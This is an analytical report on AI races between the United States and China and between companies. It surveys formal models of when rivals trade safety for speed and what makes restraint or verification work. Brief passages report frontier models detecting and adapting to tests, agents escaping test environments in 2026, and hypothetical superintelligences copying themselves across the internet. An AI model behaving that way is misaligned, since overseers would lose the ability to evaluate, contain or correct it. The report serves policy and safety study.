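# Competition and cooperation in AI: whether dangerous deployments can be limited while rivalry in medicine, energy and defence continues

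## What it means to compete within limits

The United States and China both use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for new drugs, and each wants its own companies to find them first. The effects of this rivalry are mostly good. If a Chinese laboratory finds a cancer drug before an American one does, American patients still gain a treatment, although some American shareholders lose money.

Now suppose that each of the two governments deploys an autonomous system before anyone has tested it properly, such as an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in enemy computer networks and attacks them without waiting for orders. Each government hurries because it thinks the other is hurrying. If an agent misjudges its target or spreads beyond it, hospitals and power stations in both countries may shut down, with no less damage to the country whose government was more careful.

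Competition within limits means that rivals bar or delay certain dangerous deployments and compete freely in everything else, including drug development. This applies to companies as well as states, because the developers of the most capable systems compete with both domestic and foreign rivals.

### The terms

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states gain from being ahead of rivals in AI and so have a reason to trade safety for speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that several such races run at once, among states, firms and researchers. Whether the United States and China are in one is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt it. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it means to be first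 to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human being), and the United States has loosened its export controls enough to let some advanced Nvidia chips go to China. They worry that talk of a race could start one.

A deployment is dangerous if the system's failure or misuse could cause catastrophic harm beyond its owner. Deployment includes a developer's internal use of a new model, for example to write code or help build the next model. Rendall and colleagues describe how a superintelligent system with its own aims might copy itself across the internet or break into critical systems, which would require a network connection but not a public release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, compares AI testing to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, but concedes that models, unlike cars, keep changing after release. Unlike a car still in the factory, a model can also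 harm outsiders before it is released, so a rule on public release alone covers only part of the danger.

A shared hazard is a risk that one competitor's choices create for all of them. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) gives self-driving cars as an example of a hazard that is not shared. If one malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local, and each country can deal with it through its own regulations and courts. By contrast, a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers people everywhere. Whether a hazard is shared therefore depends on how far the harm can spread rather than on autonomy alone.

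A dual-use technology can serve both harmless and harmful ends. An AI system that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both owners who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them. Dual use also feeds the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper from Donald Trump's first term, already described an acute security dilemma between the two countries and predicted that AI in weapons could worsen it. Abraham and colleagues, citing older literature on arms races, note that the dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

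These possibilities are no longer remote. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, to use in strengthening their own systems. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI agents that write code now play a crucial part in building new AI systems, and the leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. In several incidents in 2026, agents left their developers' test environments.

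### Why rivals race when neither wants to

Most of the argument about AI races draws on two simple games from game theory. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates both with nuclear weapons. In the first game, two states decide whether to build a bomb. Building costs 1, and a state that builds while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. In the second, both states already have bombs and decide whether to strike. Each can retaliate if attacked, but striking first weakens the other's retaliation. The table gives one state's payoffs.

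| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | −2 |
| Build | +1 | −1 |
| Do not strike | 0 | −5 |
| Strike | −2 | −4 |

The decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whether its rival builds (−1 instead of −2) or not (+1 instead of 0), so both build and end at −1, although both would have preferred 0. The decision to strike is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself (0 instead of −2), and prefers to strike if it expects a strike. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both stable once both sides expect them.

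According to the essay, whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it has built. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster that ruins everyone, and *p* the probability that a superintelligence turns out uncontrollable. A state that builds while its rival pauses gets *W* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *D* with probability *p*. If both pause, each gets 0. Building alone is therefore worse than pausing together whenever *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), and above that point the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad.

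The argument's weakness is that it depends on how large the people in charge believe *W* is compared with *D*. A reader of the essay objected that leaders are not impartial, and that someone who expects a friendly superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning soon very highly. The higher *W* is, the likelier disaster has to be before restraint is the better choice. The author replied that few officials think that way, though the heads of AI companies might. Neither offered evidence about what leaders believe.

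Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, find the same two possible outcomes with a different model. In it, exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. A rush by either country reduces both payoffs by *c*. Before subtracting *c*, a country that rushes against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the winner's advantage. If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries can hold back, because neither benefits from rushing while the other is careful. For example, if the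 winner's advantage is 100 and rushing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, the gain is 30, so a *c* of 40 would deter a rush but a *c* of 20 would not.

Even when both countries would prefer mutual restraint, each rushes if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma. It argues that the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage makes racing attractive but also extremely dangerous, since it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. This conclusion depends on both governments seeing the danger. The RAND model also assumes that the two countries agree about the risks, though the paper acknowledges that real governments may not. A government that thinks the danger is small is still in a prisoner's dilemma, with reason to race even if its rival sincerely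 wants to cooperate.

Rivals who compete within limits remain rivals but choose not to do certain things to each other. The idea that enemies can have common interests is much older than AI. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on it, and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces their definition. They wrote that military relations between potential enemies are never pure conflict. Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) used the example of measures against surprise attack to argue that a state working on them with its enemy is still pursuing its own military policy. *The Future of Arms Control* makes clear that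 arms control does not have to mean fewer arms.

### Three answers

Some people want to race without new limits because they regard the lead itself as security. This is broadly the position of the Trump administration, which has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Its official aim, quoted in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most careful version of the case in June 2024, writing that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, spend the time on safety, and then negotiate from strength.

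Rendall and colleagues find two gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China will not react while America pulls ahead, and that Washington will want to use its lead for safety when the moment comes. Slowing down for safety would also be hard if America needed to go at full speed to keep its lead. The Trump administration has still adopted some limits. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and that Trump signed an executive order under which companies work with the government on the risks of their models. The restriction on foreign access fits the logic of a race better than the executive order does.

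Others would limit the dangerous part of AI and compete on the rest. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wants competition on capabilities and cooperation on guardrails. Kyle Chan, interviewed in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), thinks the two countries can "compete vigorously" while they reduce shared risks. The think tank CNAS (2026) advises the United States and its allies to compete with China and cooperate with it where possible.

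The proposals that share this slogan differ widely, and several involve no agreed limit. Castro calls for joint research and shared incident reports, but says explicitly that he does not mean shared rules. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and engineers to exchange good practice, without making either side's restraint conditional on the other's. They say red lines might come later, once some trust exists. Chan goes further and proposes common, nonbinding guidelines, including basic restrictions on dangerous model behaviour so that a terrorist could not simply pick the laxest model. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official with whom MacCarthy and Schonander disagree, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) call for commitments that each country can verify, probably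 by tracking the use of computing power.

These differences matter because the two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, talk and shared research may be enough, because they can persuade each side that the other sees the danger. In a prisoner's dilemma they change nothing, and only a commitment with a penalty for breaking it will work. Brundage and Werner also concede that, because AI is such a general technology, competition and safety are deeply intertwined in practice. This is a problem for every version of the middle course.

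Backers of a moratorium see that as reason enough to halt the whole frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time and the work of building their successors. The calls for restriction that Rendall and colleagues list include the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in giant AI experiments, and Anthony Aguirre's case for choosing not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. On this view, the danger comes from the system rather than the task, so no part of the frontier can safely be exempted, even if a superintelligence that its makers cannot control is first used for cancer research.

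A moratorium would need monitoring that states may refuse to accept. It may also not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms are likely in the long run to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. But a moratorium is closer to limited competition than its opponents suppose, because a ban on superhuman general-purpose systems would still let companies compete, within very tight limits, on narrower ones. Supporters and opponents mainly disagree about where to set the limits.

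In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put its effort into avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

### Three tests

Competition within limits can work only if competitors gain less from recklessness than from restraint. This test of reward is the RAND model's comparison between the value of rushing and the harm it does. A government or a company can try to change either one.

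The rivals also need a line between the uses they bar and the uses they permit. This line is hard to draw because the same technology can serve both. Even when the line is clear, a competitor that stays out of the barred uses loses some civil and defensive benefits. If a ban on a dangerous biological model also rules out half of drug discovery, few governments will keep to it for long.

Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It has to be fast enough to detect a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back, while there is still time to act. The time between detecting a breakout and being overtaken by it is the response window. Verification also carries risks, because inspectors may see sensitive information. Donald Brennan, who edited another early book on arms control, proposed in 1961 that control measures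 should reduce the hazards of armament by more than the risk they introduce.

Each test draws on different evidence. For reward, formal models show what would make recklessness advantageous, and experiments and surveys show whether people respond to those incentives as modelled. What companies did in 2026, when holding back cost them money, is a more demanding test of reward than either. Evidence on the line, and on what is lost by keeping to it, comes from medicine and energy, where firms have long competed under safety rules, and from defence and restricted access, meaning the release of a capability first, or only, to vetted users. Evidence on the check comes from technical studies of verification and the public record of what governments have so far been willing to let others see. The history of arms control is relevant to all three tests, but it transfers imperfectly because inspectors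 could count missiles and aircraft, whereas AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is hard to count.

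## Formal models: why a race rewards recklessness

The RAND model gives each country two choices, to rush or not to rush. Real developers can choose how much safety to give up, from skipping one test to skipping all of them, and their choice depends partly on how close the nearest rival is. Other race models include that choice. These models can show which conditions reward recklessness, but they rest on assumptions rather than data about how companies or states have behaved, and most of the papers are drafts or working papers that have not been peer reviewed.

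### How much safety a leader can afford

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report later published as a journal article (2016). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

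A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore how much more a team values its own safe success than a rival's, as a fraction of the gap between its own safe success and a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore overtakes if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can choose safety of at most *d*/*e* without being overtaken, which is the formula Armstrong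 and colleagues give. If the lead is at least *e*, the leader can take every precaution.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader can set its safety at 0.25 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, which would gain it nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.05 to it (0.25 × 0.2). Halving enmity to 0.4, with both teams' capabilities unchanged, lets the leader raise its safety to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 50 per cent.

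Doubling the lead would have done the same. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead lets the United States slow down for safety. But safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a country that doubles its lead by means that also double its rival's enmity gains no safety.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the teams choose only once, that they agree about how dangerous their systems are, and that the highest score always wins. It also caps enmity at 1, so no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

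### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that giving teams more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and complete precautions lower a team's score by one point. The paper's formulas then give a disaster probability of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

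A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Public knowledge of capabilities can therefore make disaster more likely, but it can have the opposite effect when enmity is lower and capability matters little. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, the same formulas give an 82 per cent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 73 per cent when each knows both.

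This complicates the case for verification, which requires rivals to see some of each other's work. However, the model includes no agreement, so the rivals learn how close the race is but not whether anyone is keeping a promise. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023) shows that the danger of openness depends on how decisive the race is. It keeps the earlier set-up but lets luck affect the outcome. The probability that a state with score *k* beats a rival with score *j* is exp(*mk*)/(exp(*mk*) + exp(*mj*)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 in the score gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if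 *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model again gives the formula *d*/*e*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. In the plotted case, with enmity of 0.9, this happens when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives about a 77 per cent chance of winning. Below that point, rivals who can see each other are safer, because they often find that they are too far apart for recklessness to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The authors expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when developers are still searching for something that works.

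They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take to build, and the country invested heavily in the Manhattan Project.

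Their example of the race for intercontinental missiles is less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The mistaken belief cannot explain the missiles they built after learning it was wrong.

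Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter too, because both sides test dangerous systems along the way. This is probably closer to AI, where trailing companies still deploy powerful models. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the danger depends on its rival's choices. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, their formula gives 45 per cent less safety if both sides' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count.

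### When the laggard gambles

In these models, the competitors cannot delay deployment until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that can wait. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. Its knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

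A laggard gambles on the inferior technology it already has if it minds losing a great deal and that technology has a decent chance of winning. Such a laggard may become more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. If the laggard minds losing only moderately, or its technology is poor, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

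Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about close races when capabilities are known, because the teams in their model have no chance to learn. The later paper, by Stafford and colleagues, seems more realistic. If it is right, the risk may be greatest when a hostile rival is slightly behind. Export controls could leave China in that position if they slow it down without putting it out of the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help laggards catch up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

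Safety research has a less reliable effect. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the leader deploys it, and above 20 per cent neither does. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would start using a technology they had been avoiding, an effect economists call risk compensation.

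That is a real but limited objection to the joint safety research that Castro and others recommend. It applies when rivals are holding back because they fear the technology. Where enmity is high, rivals are more likely to be deploying already, and then safer technology does reduce the danger. Large improvements in safety help in either case.

### The most reckless competitor

Polborn's working paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) models a contest in which each competitor decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but loosening them beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger therefore depends entirely on the competitor that loosens its restrictions most.

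A competitor that is stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. So all competitors settle at the same level of strictness, even if some care much less about winning than others. The one that cares most about winning determines which levels can last. Dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being careful alone. A safer equilibrium may also exist, and the competitors might reach it if they trusted one another, as in the stag hunt. But if the contest is decisive enough, the safer equilibrium disappears, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe.

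Polborn works out an example in which two competitors race for a prize, and a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as the prize is worth. If a technology 10 per cent stronger than the rival's wins 57 per cent of the time, the safest equilibrium carries a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the same advantage wins 95 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 42 per cent.

With five competitors, the two figures fall to about 4 and 32 per cent. Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors, as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for the competitor that causes it.

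A year later he and two co-authors reached a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, or a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances.

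The 2025 and 2026 papers disagree because their assumptions differ. In the 2025 paper, an extra competitor brings its own technology, and the danger depends only on the most reckless competitor. In the 2026 paper, extra firms divide up what the industry already has. Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree with the later paper. In their example with public capabilities between 0 and 2 and maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. So the models give some support to mergers between AI companies, but not enough to rely on. They are less helpful for the United States and China, which cannot merge and which would be in Polborn's worst case if they were the only two competitors that mattered.

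### The prize and the shared hazard

A race rewards recklessness because the winner gets a prize and because everyone else bears part of the risk. In a November 2026 working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to measure these two effects separately.

The paper models three companies during a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

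A company that goes slower knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level, which adds to the danger. In Gan's main case the extra knowledge matters more, so delay makes everyone safer.

He then calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a company accepts it. Waiting lowers a company's expected value by 0.25 per cent because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize get worse, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But a company that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together, and it ignores the benefit to the other two. A month's delay by all three would therefore have to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before any one of them would choose to wait. Under a rule that slows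 everyone equally, nobody's odds change and the benefit to all three counts, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough.

The table shows what follows.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
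| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule that stretches takeoff to 69 months leaves almost no computing power for capability research, so it is close to a moratorium on frontier development. It would still allow competition within limits, because the companies could sell their existing models to hospitals or energy firms and use nearly all their computing power for that. But a government that would tolerate only a year's delay would still face a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

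The share of the racing that Gan attributes to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If speed stops affecting the prize, 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If each company first takes full account of the hazard it creates, the prize accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average is 65 per cent, but there is no single correct split because the two causes multiply each other.

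None of these numbers is an estimate of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are scenario judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of the incentive to win at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore calculates what a common rule would change if companies raced that hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

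The results also depend on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the prize explains 44 per cent of the gap on average. Below about 12 per cent, the model cannot be fitted, because companies would race at least that hard even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

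The assumption that safety knowledge grows with time matters even more. If it did not grow during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the companies. The model also leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what outsiders lose in a catastrophe, so the 69 months are best for the companies as a group but not necessarily for society.

### What slows the race in Gan's model

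Complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would add to a single hazard that threatened them all equally. Both reasons for racing would disappear. Gan presents this as an ideal. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals. The model defines catastrophe as a failure or loss of control of AI, so it leaves out another obvious danger of openness, that terrorists can read the findings too.

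One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one company cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. If all three voluntarily promised to slow down, the promise would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

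Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because it does not limit how fast companies develop AI and so leaves the reward for speed unchanged. Turning its terms into law would not change that reward either.

The audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every company to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. That is a larger reduction than one company achieves by almost stopping its capability research. The chance would fall further if the companies did not respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power. With the same spending on safety, a common rule on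 speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

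## Formal models: what makes restraint pay

Suppose two states each gain 4 from using AI in medicine, energy and business. (All the numbers here are invented for illustration.) Each can also race to build a dangerous system. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 3. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Each state that races also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 20, which lowers both states' expected payoffs by 2. The table gives one state's payoffs.

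| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −1 |
| Race | 5 | 0 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and end at 0, although both could have had 4.

If the advantage fell from 3 to 1.5, perhaps because the two states had agreed to share part of what the system produces, a state that raced alone would get 3.5, less than the 4 it would get if it held back too. Against a rival that raced, it would get 0.5 by holding back and 0 by racing. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, and each state would still keep everything it earns from civil AI.

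This assumes that a state can stay out of the dangerous use without losing any of its civil gains. A ban that also covered some models chemists use to design drugs would take away a share *k* of those gains. Restraint would then give 4 − 4*k* against a restrained rival and 0.5 − 4*k* against a racing one, while racing would still give 3.5 and 0 respectively. Once *k* exceeds 0.125, racing is better in both cases and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

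*k* is the share of civil and defensive benefit that a competitor loses by staying out of the barred uses. Restraint can hold at a higher *k* when the winner's advantage is smaller. With an advantage of 0.5 instead of 1.5, it would hold until *k* reached 0.375. Rivals who shrink the winner's advantage can therefore maintain restraint with a less precise line between barred and permitted uses.

### Racing and pacing

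The two states in this example choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 working paper by Fudenberg and Koh, instead models two firms that can change course at any time and see what the other does, to find out when they would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full-speed development. A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise as its own capability grows and fall, by less, as its rival's grows.

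A racing firm always develops at full speed, while a pacing firm develops no faster than safety work can match. When two pacing firms are level, they advance together along the threshold. When one is behind, it develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader usually waits.

Which pattern can last depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, that the threshold rises at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far above it the leader goes. The paper's formulas then give three regions:

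- If the risk is below 5 per cent a year, firms cannot keep up joint pacing. Their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 5 per cent if both paced, and the danger is too small to make up the difference.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm prefers pacing if the other paces too, as in the stag hunt.
- Above 10 per cent, racing at all times is no longer stable. Even if its rival never slows down, a leader gains by keeping to the threshold until the rival catches up.

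Below 5 per cent, the firms earn more by racing together, so they face no dilemma. The model leaves out the losses a disaster would impose on everyone else, so society might still want the firms to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of those losses.

In the middle region, the firms can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops. But they have to start before capabilities are far above the threshold. Beyond that point, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would lose too much growth while waiting for safety work to catch up and would be exposed to disaster in the meantime.

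The model assumes both firms know where the threshold is. Nobody can measure it for real AI systems, and firms that disagreed about it would disagree about who had exceeded the pace.

### What rivals can see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and revealing it, pacing becomes harder to sustain. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead of six months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it cannot erase that lead.

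In the example above, if firms also discount future profits by 30 per cent a year, pacing survives a delay of about two years when the risk of disaster is 7 per cent a year, but only about five months when the risk is 5.5 per cent. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that openness can make teams more reckless, because the teams in their model choose only once. Firms that can see and respond to each other's choices can each make their own restraint depend on the other's.

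In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how this works when firms can permanently stop development. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then want to stop too. If firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a long enough delay, both may keep developing until a disaster occurs.

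Faster detection can also do harm. If a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, quick detection gives it a reason to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before it stops too. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore rule out an early stop, which becomes possible again only when detection is very fast.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) expects the effect of openness to change during a race. While both sides are far from AGI, verification reassures them, so they can spend time on safety. Near the end, a laggard may learn through verification that its rival is about to win, and may then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The race at that stage resembles the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the loser may have no chance to respond.

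### Whether a worse disaster deters

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a higher risk of disaster makes restraint more attractive. Tan, by contrast, argues that the size of a shared disaster does not deter anyone. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, that it has a 50 per cent chance of working safely, and that failure does 100 in damage to each of two states, whichever deploys first. If the system works, the state that deployed first gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing. The expected loss from failure is 50 for both states, so it does not affect a state's choice between being first and being second.

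With these numbers, a state prefers to be first whenever the prize is worth more than 20. Counting its own expected loss from a disaster, it gains from deployment only if the prize exceeds 120, and the two states together gain only if the prize exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", and a worse disaster widens it.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that a state chooses between deploying first and letting its rival deploy an equally dangerous system, so that holding back never makes a disaster less likely. Tan defends this on the grounds that the race is already under way and each side has to assume that the other will keep accelerating. If that is right, fear of disaster will not slow either side down. But if the rival might also hold back, or if each deployment adds its own danger, as in the example with the two states, then restraint becomes more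 attractive as the potential disaster gets worse.

### Close races and truces

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses can still win, and then its system is safe.

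The outcome depends on how far apart the states are, how large the winner's advantage is, how uncertain the technology is, and how much harm a loss of control would do compared with the benefit of a safe win. The paper describes four possible "worlds".

| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause only if the other does |
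| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe would cost too much to be worth risking |

They write that Preemption prevails when the two states are nearly level, because that is when cutting corners is most tempting.

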